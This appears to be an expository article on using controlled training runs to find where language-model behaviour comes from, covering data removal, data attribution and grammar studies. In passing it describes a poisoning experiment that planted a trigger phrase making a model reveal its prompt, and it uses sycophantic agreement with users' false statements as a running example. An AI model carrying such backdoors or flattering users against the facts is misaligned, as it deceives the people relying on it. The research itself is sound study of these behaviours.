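# Training language models as experiments: how data, objectives and architecture give rise to behaviour

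## What does it mean to treat a language model as an experimental object?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Companies train such models mainly to build assistants and other products, and much of the research on them examines the finished system. Some researchers instead train models to find out where a model's behaviour comes from. Behaviour here means what a model tends to output across a defined set of situations, as measured by a stated evaluation. For example, an evaluation might measure how often a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, or how often it agrees with a user who is wrong. In a training experiment, researchers change one part of the training and compare the resulting model with a control model, which went through the same training without the change.

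### From raw text to assistant

A language model is trained on text, which a small program called the tokenizer cuts into tokens. These are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, says that a word usually becomes one to three tokens. He illustrates the training task with the sentence about the quick brown fox, where the model is given everything up to "lazy" and has to predict "dog". The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

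The network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, start at random values. At each position in the text, the training program calculates a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. If that token was "dog" and the network gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; if the probability was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to more text.

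Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example of these stages because its developers published the data, code and intermediate results. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that pretraining ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. In midtraining, the developers continued next-token prediction on a further 100 billion tokens, chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering. They included some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. They then trained it briefly on 50 or 100 billion tokens to adapt it to long documents. The result was a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant.

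Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning keeps next-token prediction but applies it to example conversations and solutions. Preference optimisation raises the probability of the better response in a pair relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

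A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training, so a series of checkpoints records how the model changed. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, Misra and Kim (2024) trained five copies of one small network on the same text with the same tokenizer, varying only the initial weights, to make sure that their results were not due to chance in a single run.

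Checkpoints can leave a messier record than the definition suggests. The developers of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, ran midtraining several times with the data in different orders, and for the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (weights), they merged several of those runs into one model. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which follows social bias through all the stages of Olmo 2, therefore uses a single run to represent the midtraining of each of these models. The last checkpoint of that run is closely related to the model that went on to post-training, but isn't identical to it.

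### What an experimenter can change

Everything in this process falls under three headings: data, objective and architecture.

Data is the text a language model learns from. Someone who has never seen a recipe for bread might still work one out from recipes for cake and pizza. To find out whether a language model can do the same, researchers would delete every bread recipe from the training text, train a new model on the rest and ask it for a bread recipe.

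The objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. Suppose one office apprentice gets marks for guessing the next word of a real letter, and another gets marks for writing letters that customers like. The second may well learn to flatter, even though both read the same letters.

Architecture is the fixed structure of the network, as distinct from the weights it learns. If that structure limits how far back in the text the network can draw information, more data will not remove the limit. The network is like a person reading a novel through a slot that shows five words at a time, who will soon lose track of who "she" is.

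Training stages differ in whether they change the data, the objective or both. Midtraining and supervised fine-tuning mainly change the data, while preference optimisation and reinforcement learning also change the objective. A finding that some behaviour "comes from post-training" therefore attributes it to several changes at once, and an experimenter who wants to find the cause has to test them separately.

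### Testing, dissecting, retraining

Suppose a chat model tends to agree with users' false statements. The easiest way to study this is to test the finished model. Researchers can vary the false statement, its wording and the user's apparent expertise to learn how often and under what conditions the model agrees. This works even with a commercial model whose makers disclose nothing. But several training histories would produce the same results. The model may have learned this from polite conversation in its pretraining text, or from human raters who preferred agreeable answers.

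In another approach, researchers record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to an output, and alter some of them to see whether the output changes. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025), a methods guide for psychologists, describes one such technique, activation patching, which copies activations from one context into another to find the components responsible for an ability. Researchers can use this kind of work to identify what in the network produces the agreement now, but not how the weights came to be that way.

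The remaining option is to train a new model. Researchers with the training data and code could repeat the post-training with preference data in which raters never favoured agreement over accuracy, and then give both models the same test. Only this method varies how the model was trained.

Reading a series of checkpoints lies somewhere between testing and retraining, since it observes a history without altering it. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) defends the practice by analogy with child psychology, where the study of development reveals things that a snapshot does not. *How2Everything* (2026) provides a simple example. It follows the scores of Olmo 2 models on How2Bench, a test of writing how-to procedures:

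| Point in training | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest pretraining checkpoint tested | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| End of pretraining | 1.59 | 10.43 |
| After midtraining | 6.39 | 22.29 |
| After post-training | 5.96 | 27.36 |

Both models improved sharply during midtraining. Post-training then improved the larger model's score and slightly lowered the smaller model's. These results narrow the search, but they don't show which part of the midtraining data was responsible, or whether extra training on ordinary web text would have produced some of the same improvement. To find out, someone has to rerun midtraining without the suspected part.

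Controlled training experiments are expensive at full scale. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 specialised processors, or roughly $2.75 million at market rates. Adding a control model would double that, and training each of the two conditions with five seeds would bring the total to ten times the original cost. So experimenters usually either train very small models from scratch or take a public checkpoint and vary only the later training. Small models may be too weak to show the behaviour in question, and the effects of later training can depend on earlier training that the experimenter did not control. For example, Ettinger and colleagues note that in reinforcement learning, rewards unrelated to correctness can appear to work as well as real ones when earlier training data happens to contain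 the test questions. They released a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with overlapping material removed, partly so that others could study the influence of the earlier data.

### Understanding by building

The idea of learning about minds by building things is older than language models. In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined a series of small carts with sensors wired to motors. Even very simple wiring makes a cart turn towards a light or away from it, and an onlooker is tempted to say that the cart likes or fears the light. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing the book, describes its plan as making the carts more complicated until people can't resist describing them in mental terms. He also cites Braitenberg's principle of uphill analysis and downhill synthesis, meaning that it is easier to design a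 mechanism that produces some behaviour than to work out an unknown mechanism from the behaviour alone.

Researchers had by then used a more formal version of this approach for decades. Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2024), in *The Simulative Role of Neural Language Models in Brain Language Processing*, trace the synthetic method from mid-twentieth-century cybernetics through Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote programs to reproduce the steps people reported while solving logic problems. Researchers using the method start with a hypothesis about how a natural system works, build a machine that embodies it, and check whether the machine behaves like the original. Angius and colleagues' best example is RoboLobster, a wheeled robot that tested an account of how lobsters find food. It had two chemical sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side, so that it would steer towards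 the stronger scent. In a tank, it found the source from 60 centimetres away but failed from 100, even when the builders changed the spacing of the sensors and the robot's starting direction. They rejected the simple hypothesis and concluded that at the greater distance the scent was too scattered to indicate a direction.

Language models fit this tradition badly, as Angius and colleagues point out. Nobody designs them to embody a hypothesis about language in the brain, and their abilities emerge in training instead of following from a specification. The finished network is also about as opaque as the brain. Braitenberg's downhill route, understanding a system by building it, therefore does not work here in its original form. But the builder knows, or can know, what went into the training. In a training experiment, the researcher builds the hypothesis into the training and lets the mechanism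 form by itself.

Biologists have long used controlled rearing, in which they decide what a young animal experiences and then test what it can do. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that newborn chicks, each raised with a single virtual object, learned to recognise it if it had surfaces but failed if it was a line drawing of the same object. The method carries over to networks almost unchanged. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, rebuilt the chicks' chambers in a video game engine, recorded what an agent moving through them would see, and trained vision networks on those images alone. The networks came to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*,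 restricted where the simulated agent could look or move, and networks trained on the restricted views failed to develop a sense of shape. For language models, controlled rearing means training on deliberately altered text.

The networks themselves came from connectionism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* article defines as an approach to human cognition that uses artificial neural networks as mathematical models. Its best-known early result came in 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to produce English past tenses. The network had no explicit rules, and its learning curve resembled that of children. Critics asked what such a success explained. If nobody can say how a network reproduces what children do, the network needs explaining too.

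Michael McCloskey's 1991 article *Networks and Theories* gave an answer that researchers still use. He argued that connectionist networks can help researchers develop theories of cognition, though the networks are neither theories themselves nor simulations of theories. He compared them to animal models. A laboratory rat is not a theory of human memory, but it resembles humans in some respects, and researchers can perform experiments on it that they could not perform on people. The results suggest theories to test.

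Misra and Kim take up McCloskey's proposal explicitly. They trained networks of 8.4 million parameters on about four million words of speech addressed to children, then introduced an invented verb, "to pilk", in a single sentence of the form "Lucy pilked the ball to Teddy" or "Lucy pilked Teddy the ball". They measured how readily each network accepted the verb in the other form. By varying the sentence systematically, they developed two new hypotheses about children, and they designed laboratory experiments that could test them. One hypothesis is that children extend a new verb more or less readily depending on how well the order of the nouns fits what the conversation has already made prominent. Before Misra and Kim could use the networks to generate hypotheses, the networks had to show some competence in grammar and reproduce what earlier studies had found in children.

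Rats and humans share much of their biology through common ancestry, which gives a reason to expect a result to transfer. Language models have no comparable link to humans, and this is the obvious weakness in treating them as model organisms. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Ev Fedorenko, who studies language in the brain, argues for using them anyway because no animal has human language. The field therefore never had a model organism, and language models are the first candidate. This is a reason to try them, but it does not show that any particular result will transfer to people. The analogy looks considerably better when the target is another language model, because a small transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models) and a large commercial one share a basic design, an initial objective and much of the same kind of training text.

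### The great experiment and its missing controls

Rothschild describes the development of AI as "one of the most expensive and ambitious scientific experiments in human history". He argues that it counts as an experiment even though how a network behaves after a given training is a matter of calculation, like a result in arithmetic. For systems of this size, he says, nobody can find out the result except by building them, and simulating the system amounts to building it. This argument seems right, and it justifies training experiments generally.

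Commercial development, however, makes a poor experiment. A company that replaces one model with the next typically changes the data, the size and the post-training together, and it keeps most of the details secret. Publishing the details does not by itself show what each change did. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Olmo 2 Instruct scored 49.2 and Olmo 3.1 Think, also with 32 billion parameters, scored 96.2. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 37.2 to 30.9. Between the two models, the developers had replaced the pretraining mix, revised midtraining, added the long-document stage and rebuilt post-training around step-by-step reasoning. Any of these changes might explain the drop in factual recall, and we can't tell which from comparing the two models. Developers do run smaller controlled tests, and the Olmo team tried out individual data sources before adopting them.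 But developers use those tests to choose the recipe that scores best, and once they have chosen it, they have little reason to train the other versions needed to explain why it does.

Rothschild's main conclusion runs into the same difficulty. He argues that only AI systems trained extensively on natural language reason well across many domains, and he infers that language itself makes general reasoning tractable. But language models differ from game-playing and vision systems in architecture, objective and scale as well as in data. Rothschild denies that the other systems' narrow purposes explain the gap, and he may be right. A training experiment could test his conclusion by training similar networks with the same amount of computation, some on text and others on video, and comparing how well they reason across domains.

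Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a single model that matches human performance shows at most that such a match is possible. To learn which features are necessary for the match, researchers have to compare architectures, training regimes or versions of the model with a part removed.

### A modest stance and a strong one

Treating language models as synthetic cognitive systems can mean two things. The modest version borrows controlled rearing, developmental series and carefully matched test items from psychology and biology, because these methods suit any system that learns and is hard to see into. It makes no claim about minds. Lin's guide is similarly cautious. It shows psychologists how to use language models to simulate people and investigate cognitive processes, but states that the models process text without genuine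 cognition or consciousness. The strong version holds that the models have cognition and that the experiments study it. Rothschild comes close to this position on reasoning. He argues that the models must be drawing inferences, because the training data could not contain ready answers to everything people ask.

Researchers often don't say which version they hold. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) finds no unified account of what language models are for in cognitive science. Some researchers use them as proofs of concept, to show that an idea matters for a task. Others treat them as cognitive models, which are supposed to perform the same function as the human system.

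Most training experiments need only the modest version. If researchers remove a construction from the training text and the model still prefers its grammatical form, they have learned something about that text and that model, whether or not the model understands language. The same holds for an experiment that adds documents about dishonest machines and counts how often the model then deceives, provided that the evaluation defines which outputs count as deception. Misra and Kim's study also needs only the modest version, because experiments with children will test whether its hypotheses are true.

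The strong version is necessary when the conclusion is about a mind, for instance that a model holds a belief or has a human bias for the same reason people do. Experiments on what models say about themselves are close to the border between the two versions. Under the modest version, researchers can use a control model to test whether training on stories about conscious machines makes a model claim feelings more often. Comparing the two models' rates would not settle whether any of the claims are true.

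## How is a training experiment designed, and what does it measure?

The result of a training experiment is the difference between the changed models and their controls. Let *Y*(*D*, *O*, *A*, *s*) be a model's score after training on data *D* with objective *O*, architecture *A* and seed *s*. The effect of changing the data from *D* to *D′* is then the difference between the average scores over several seeds:

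effect of the change = mean of *Y*(*D′*, *O*, *A*, *s*) − mean of *Y*(*D*, *O*, *A*, *s*)

Suppose three assistants trained on ordinary preference data agree with 38, 40 and 42% of users' false statements. Three others, trained on ratings that never rewarded agreement, agree with 28, 30 and 32%. Changing the ratings lowers the average rate of agreement by 10 percentage points. The remaining 30% has some other cause, which this experiment doesn't identify.

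*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies the statistical definition of a causal effect to developers' decisions. For each choice *a*, such as a mixture of training data, *Y*(*a*) is the outcome that choice would produce, and the effect of choosing *a* over *a′* is the average of *Y*(*a*) − *Y*(*a′*). A doctor never sees the same patient both with and without a drug, but researchers who train networks can come much closer to that comparison. They can start two models from the same weights and feed them the same text in the same order, apart from the change being tested.

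Records of past use are a poor substitute for a controlled experiment. Frauen and colleagues describe a service that sends harder questions to its larger model, so its logs may show the larger model doing worse. Experimenters who assign the training data themselves avoid this problem, but they can still choose a bad evaluation. If an AI judge is biased towards long answers, for example, collecting more of its judgments makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

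### When one effect depends on another

The same change in data may do more in one architecture than in another. This is an interaction, and its size is the difference between two effects:

[*Y*(*D′*, *O*, *A′*) − *Y*(*D*, *O*, *A′*)] − [*Y*(*D′*, *O*, *A*) − *Y*(*D*, *O*, *A*)]

Each term is again an average over seeds. If the result is zero, the data change has the same effect in both architectures. Replacing *A* and *A′* with two objectives gives the interaction between data and objective. Either way, researchers have to train all four combinations, and each additional factor with two settings doubles the number of models.

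*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) varied three factors to study memorisation. It trained eight models, covering every combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens) and the presence or absence of inserted texts. The insertions included book passages, biographies and test questions, each randomly assigned to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Together they made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus. The models trained on more text memorised the same insertions less well, and the larger models memorised them after fewer repetitions. The number of times a model must see a passage to memorise it therefore depends on both the model's size and the amount of training text.

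The answer also depends on the measure. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus had clearly lower loss on Wikipedia passages that had appeared four times, but a test of exact reproduction detected no effect until passages had appeared 16 times.

### From full training to fine-tuning

Training from scratch is the most complete form of the experiment, because the change is in place from the first step and no earlier training can counteract it. It also requires the most compute. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) needed 15 days on eight high-end processors to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. They estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model, with its data scaled up to match, would have taken several weeks on sixteen times as many processors.

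Retraining from a checkpoint takes far less compute than training from scratch. Researchers load a saved checkpoint, change the text that the model read next, and repeat only that stretch of training. For this they need the original order of the data and the optimizer state, the running averages that the training program uses to size its updates. The Olmo 2 release includes all of this. The results apply to one stretch of training, in a model that had already read a lot of text.

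Continued training and fine-tuning start from an existing model and train it on new text. They usually take the least compute, but they measure only how a text affects a model that has already learned from everything else. The same text can have a very different effect earlier in training. Wei and colleagues inserted the same material in different quarters of pretraining. A model trained on it only in the first quarter had forgotten it by the end, while one trained on it only in the last quarter memorised more than a model trained on it throughout. Adding a text late can therefore overstate the effect it would have if it were scattered through ordinary pretraining data.

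Finally, researchers can put many small experiments into one pretraining run instead of doing a separate run for each. This works only if the experiments don't interfere with each other, so Bordt and Pawelczyk tested whether they do.

### What the control model has to share

Deleting documents shortens the training data, so the changed model would train for less time as well as on different text. To prevent this, researchers usually replace what they remove. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, took substitutes from a later part of the corpus, and for more than 96% of documents they found one with exactly the same number of tokens. Wei and colleagues inserted text between existing documents, then cut each training sequence back to its original length.

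Replacing text also has a drawback, because the experiment then measures the effect of swapping one text for another. The best substitute differs from the original only in the property under study. To examine gender bias, Nadkarni and colleagues changed the gender of the pronouns in documents that mentioned a stereotyped profession. This altered less than 1% of the tokens, and the models' bias fell.

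Control items are test questions that the intervention should not affect. If scores fall on these too, the intervention has probably damaged the model in general. Experimenters can also reverse the intervention and check that the effect reverses with it. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) uses both controls to test an idea from linguistics called statistical preemption. According to this idea, people learn to avoid "explain me the problem" because they keep hearing "explain the problem to me" where the other form would have fitted. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, with five seeds. For ten verbs, one version of the data tripled the conventional form and another tripled the unconventional one, while ten control verbs received balanced data. Tripling the conventional form raised the preemption score by 0.73, but tripling the unconventional form lowered it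 by only 0.29. If the model only tracked frequency, the two effects should have been equal and opposite. Preemption theory predicts the imbalance, but it could also arise if the score had more room to rise than to fall.

Even the unmodified model used for comparison has to be chosen carefully. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training from the same weights on the same data and got different results, which they attribute to the way the work is spread across many processors. They tested the retrained models on multiple-choice questions that the original checkpoint had just learned to answer, so its score was 100% by construction. The retrained models scored between 78.0 and 89.8%. The researchers therefore used these retrained models as the baseline for models trained without certain documents. If they had used the original checkpoint, they would have blamed the missing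 documents for a drop that occurs anyway.

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) faces the same difficulty with the Hubble models. It uses the model trained without inserted test questions to estimate how the model trained with them would have scored had it never seen them. The two models occasionally give different answers even to questions that were never inserted, so the study takes all answers to those questions from the model without insertions.

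### Rewriting what a model reads

Nadkarni and colleagues asked how a model learns a fact such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". Earlier studies had found that models do better on facts whose subject and object often occur in the same documents. But those studies mostly observed already trained models, and famous places differ from obscure ones in many other ways.

The researchers began by selecting facts that Olmo 2 had just learned. A fact qualified if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, right at the current one, and still right at a fixed later point, which reduced the risk of picking lucky guesses. They then searched the text the model had read since the previous checkpoint for documents that mentioned both the subject and object of a selected fact, and replaced those documents with unrelated ones. Finally, they retrained the model from the previous checkpoint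 on the modified text, for 500 steps with the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter one. They ran each condition five times.

In a more drastic version, they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object.

| Model and training steps | Facts tested for co-occurrence | Documents replaced: both names | Documents replaced: either name | Tokens replaced: either name |
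|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 1,500–2,000 | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% | 37.3% |
| 1 billion, 2,500–3,000 | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| 7 billion, 2,000–2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% | 53.4% |
| 7 billion, 3,000–3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% | 28.2% |

Replacing the documents with both names lowered accuracy in every case, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. If co-occurrence in this stretch of text were the whole explanation, accuracy should have fallen to the baseline. The drastic version suppressed learning completely. In both versions, accuracy barely changed on the control items, which were all the facts the researchers had not targeted.

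Nadkarni and colleagues conclude that documents mentioning either entity cause the learning, not only documents mentioning both. That seems right, but the drastic version is less informative than its clean result suggests. A model trained for hundreds of steps without any text about Greece misses every statement about the capital and most of its chances to learn what "Greece" refers to. The stable control items rule out general damage to the model, but they can't separate the effects of these two losses.

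They also tried the reverse, moving documents with both names from the next stretch of text into the current one. The model learned more of the targeted facts early, but not all of them.

All of these results are limited by the matching step, because a document can mention Paris and France without mentioning capitals. The researchers had GPT-5 judge samples of the documents their search methods found. It judged that only 9.8 to 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the question set and the method. The search method also changed the measured effect. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the smaller model scored 89.8% after ordinary retraining. It scored 48.3% when the researchers replaced the documents ranked highest by a keyword search, and 59.4% when they used a search based on learned similarity. A weak effect may therefore mean only that the search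 missed the relevant documents.

### Necessary, sufficient, contributing and sole causes

Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change in the data. By that definition, documents with both names are a contributing cause of learning a fact, because models learn less without them and more when they are added.

These documents were not necessary, since the models still learned many of the facts without them. They were not sufficient either, since adding them did not teach every fact. They also can't be the only cause, because something else kept accuracy well above the baseline. The larger set of documents, those with either name, was necessary as a group during that stretch of training, but this doesn't show whether any single document in the group was necessary.

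Removing text from the training data tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and inserting text tests whether it is sufficient. Both results depend on what else the model was trained on. A single sentence might be enough to teach the capital of an invented country to a model that has already learned from text what capitals are, but have no such effect on a model with random weights.

Removal tests can miss a text's effect when another source teaches the same thing. Suppose a model could learn a fact from either of two documents. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the two separately measured effects add up to zero, but if both are removed, the model doesn't learn the fact. When removing a text has no effect, either the text played no part or something else taught the same thing.

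This is a constant problem because web text repeats the same information so often. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest several sources that may have supplied the same information as the documents they removed. Both names may have appeared together earlier in training, or the model may have connected them through a chain of other documents. Removing larger groups of text would eliminate more of these sources, but it would also make the modified data differ from the original in more ways.

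Inserting invented material avoids much of this. If nobody had written about a fictional person before the experiment, the model could only have learned about them from the inserted documents. Researchers can first search the training data for material that might already be there. Wei and colleagues deleted 7,540 training documents that matched their insertions, so that a text meant to appear four times appeared only four times. Invented material makes the experiment less realistic, however, because an invented fact has none of the related text that surrounds a real one.

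### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk ran ten experiments during a single training run. They trained a copy of the small Olmo 2 model with the same architecture, initial weights and order of data, and used the original as the control. Nine of the experiments replaced some of the text, and the tenth added noise to the numerical form of some tokens. Altogether they modified 3.7 billion of the 210 billion tokens, or 1.8%.

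Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies with a newer architecture, and all reached the same conclusions. They were conceptual replications, which aimed to reproduce the earlier findings but not the exact numbers. In one, the model's score on test questions rose by about one percentage point when the questions had leaked into the training data four times, and by 19 points when they had leaked 144 times. A poisoning experiment taught the model to reveal its prompt whenever a trigger phrase appeared. In another experiment, the model completed 74.4% of a set of texts word for word, although the training data didn't contain them in that exact form.

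One of the new experiments would be hard to do by observation. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to certain invented facts, then adjusted how often texts about them appeared in training. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about those facts correctly.

Ten experiments in one training run give ten separate results only if the experiments are independent. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each one's outcome has the same distribution when it runs alone as when it runs with any selection of the others. Checking this directly would require training a model for every combination, which would defeat the purpose of sharing one run.

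Before the main run, they test whether the experiments affect one another by briefly continuing training from an intermediate checkpoint. They replace about 1% of the data with the material for one experiment, then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeat this for each experiment, and once more with all the material together. The results form a table of how much each experiment changes the outcomes of the others. To see whether the test could detect a real dependence, they applied it to standard benchmarks, some of which contain similar questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant dependence among their own experiments. The test did not suit the experiment on word-for-word completion, so its independence from the others remains an assumption.

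The ten experiments also barely changed the model's general ability. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 held-out questions, against 55.51% for the control. This is less surprising given that 2.6 billion of the 3.7 billion modified tokens were ordinary text from the same source as the rest of the training data, and the other material made up only about 0.5% of all training tokens. The dependence test is also brief and concentrated, so it could miss an interaction that builds up slowly over a full run.

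Wei and colleagues checked their own insertions more directly, though this took more compute. They trained three additional models, one with only the copyright texts, one with only the private information and one with only the test questions. Each model's results on its own kind of material matched those of the model trained with all three.

Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend that experiments share a training run when small changes in the data have effects that are easy to detect, and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviours. By the same reasoning, an experiment that removes a third of the corpus needs its own run.

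### Estimating influence without retraining

Data attribution tries to get by without the second model. Its methods take a trained model and one of its outputs, and estimate how much each training document contributed to it. Most of them derive from influence functions, which Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write as

influence of *d* on *q* = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇L(*d*)

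Here *d* is a training document and *q* is a question with its answer. The gradient ∇L(*d*) measures how the loss on the document changes with a small change in each weight, and ∇L(*q*) does the same for the question. *H* describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. A document gets a high score if the weight changes that make it easier to predict also make the answer easier to predict. Computing *H* exactly is infeasible for a large network, so practical methods approximate it in different ways.

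Yu and colleagues tested whether such scores pick the right documents by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so that they knew which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK, a popular method, found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Documents that imitated the form of the question but were unrelated to the answer reduced TRAK's success rate to nearly zero. A plain keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

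Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the factor 1 − *p* in the gradient of the usual loss, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A model that has learned a fact well predicts its key words with confidence, so those words add almost nothing to the document's score. Repetition probably makes this worse by making the model more confident. The researchers removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

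They also tested the rankings on a different set of facts by deleting the top-ranked documents and retraining. At the largest deletion, accuracy fell by 8% with TRAK's original scores and by 40% with the corrected loss. This test requires the retraining that attribution is supposed to replace, but it is hard to see what else could show that a ranking is right.

Even a good ranking of documents would measure the effect of only one kind of change to the data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, giving it slightly more weight, and replacing a whole mixture of data. An influence function estimates the effect of a slight change in weight, which is the slope at the document's current weight. Removing the document is a much bigger change, and the slope may not hold that far. The paper also notes that adding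 up the scores of individual documents does not give the effect of the group, which is again the problem of redundancy. It adds that data which helped form an ability may be of little use once the model has learned from it.

One study they discuss, by Coalson and colleagues, ranked documents by their influence on toxic output in a small model. Dropping the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most a tenth. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Toxic passages scored high, but so did common function words and odd tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers instead penalised short clusters of high-scoring tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. The scores did reflect a real influence on toxicity, but it took repeated interventions to identify it.

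Some attribution methods measure how training examples affect a model's weights rather than its behaviour. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score each example by how far it moves the weights towards their final values. They applied this method to 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open research models, using only the saved checkpoints. Literary texts moved the weights more strongly in that direction early in training, and scientific and technical texts did so later. The method takes little computation and gives an overview of a long run, which helps in choosing where to intervene. But the distance between two sets of weights does not show what text a model will produce. The estimates are also rougher early in training. In a small model, their correlation with exact values was 0.62 near the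 start of the run and 0.95 late in the run.

### From a correlation to a controlled test

Observation and intervention work best together, and *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) combines them to study how models learn about categories. A model that has learned that airplanes are fast should extend this to red airplanes but not to airplanes with broken engines. The researchers measured the probability a model assigns to "fast" after descriptions like these, and counted how often the probabilities were in the right order.

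One study tested Pythia and Olmo 3 models on 199 pairs of a category and a feature, and examined how the training text expressed each pair. Scores tended to be lower for pairs that the text mostly stated as a bare rule ("airplanes are fast") and higher for pairs that often appeared with a supporting circumstance, such as a strong engine. But the correlations were weak, and most were not statistically significant. Pairs that people state as bare rules may also differ from other pairs in ways unrelated to the wording.

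Mun and colleagues trained models of 68 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories, into which they inserted two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. The models differed in the kind of statements they read about these categories. The model that read only bare rules retained the feature in 90% of the tests with irrelevant context, but a supporting circumstance made the feature more probable in only 3% of the tests that included one. The model that read statements with circumstances passed 62% of the tests with supporting circumstances and 35% of those with irrelevant ones. The model that read a mixture of all kinds of statement did best overall, at 51%, compared with 47% for the model that read only bare rules.

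The experiment supports the suspicion about bare rules, because this time only the wording differed. The advantage of a mixture is a new finding, since the variety of statements showed no consistent relation to the scores in the open models. The advantage is small, and the published margins of error reflect variation between checkpoints late in training, not between seeds. Another pattern in the open models remains untested. In Pythia, a strong association between category and feature in the training text went with better scores only in models of about a billion parameters or more, and a model of 68 million parameters is too small to show why.

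## What can a model learn about grammar when the examples are removed?

Deleting the documents that state a fact may have little effect on what a model learns, because other text can teach the same thing. This redundancy complicates studies of factual knowledge, but it is what researchers want to investigate in studies of grammar. People accept kinds of sentences that they have seldom or never heard, and linguists have long disagreed about whether more common sentences could have taught them to do so or whether they need some grammatical knowledge from birth. Researchers cannot remove a construction from everything a child hears, but they can delete the examples of it from a model's training text and test whether the model still learns it from the rest.

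Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data. The phrase is odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and the adjective follows the number, as in "five beautiful days". Linguists call it the AANN construction, for article, adjective, numeral and noun. A model that had only memorised this phrase would have no reason to accept "a beautiful four days". To accept "an astonishing 200 pages", a model would have to generalise well beyond particular words. It would also have to learn the construction's limits, since English speakers reject "a blue five pencils".

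### A beautiful five days

The training text came from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train a good language model on no more words than a child takes in while growing up. In *Bigger is not always better*, Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that a child takes in roughly 3 to 7 million words a year, or up to 100 million by age 12. The contest's corpus has 100 million words. Slightly more than half is transcribed or scripted speech, and the rest includes children's books, Wikipedia articles and older literature.

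Misra and Mahowald first had to find the construction in the corpus. They wrote a search pattern over text labelled with parts of speech, checked it against examples they had found by hand, and revised it. The first version found 29 of 49 examples. The last found 17 of 18, and the one it missed contained a typing error. This version found 2,448 instances in the corpus, about 0.02% of all utterances. They deleted these and repeated other utterances so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens. The models were transformers with 97 million parameters, trained from scratch with three seeds per condition. Including the runs needed to tune the learning rate, they trained 114 models in total.

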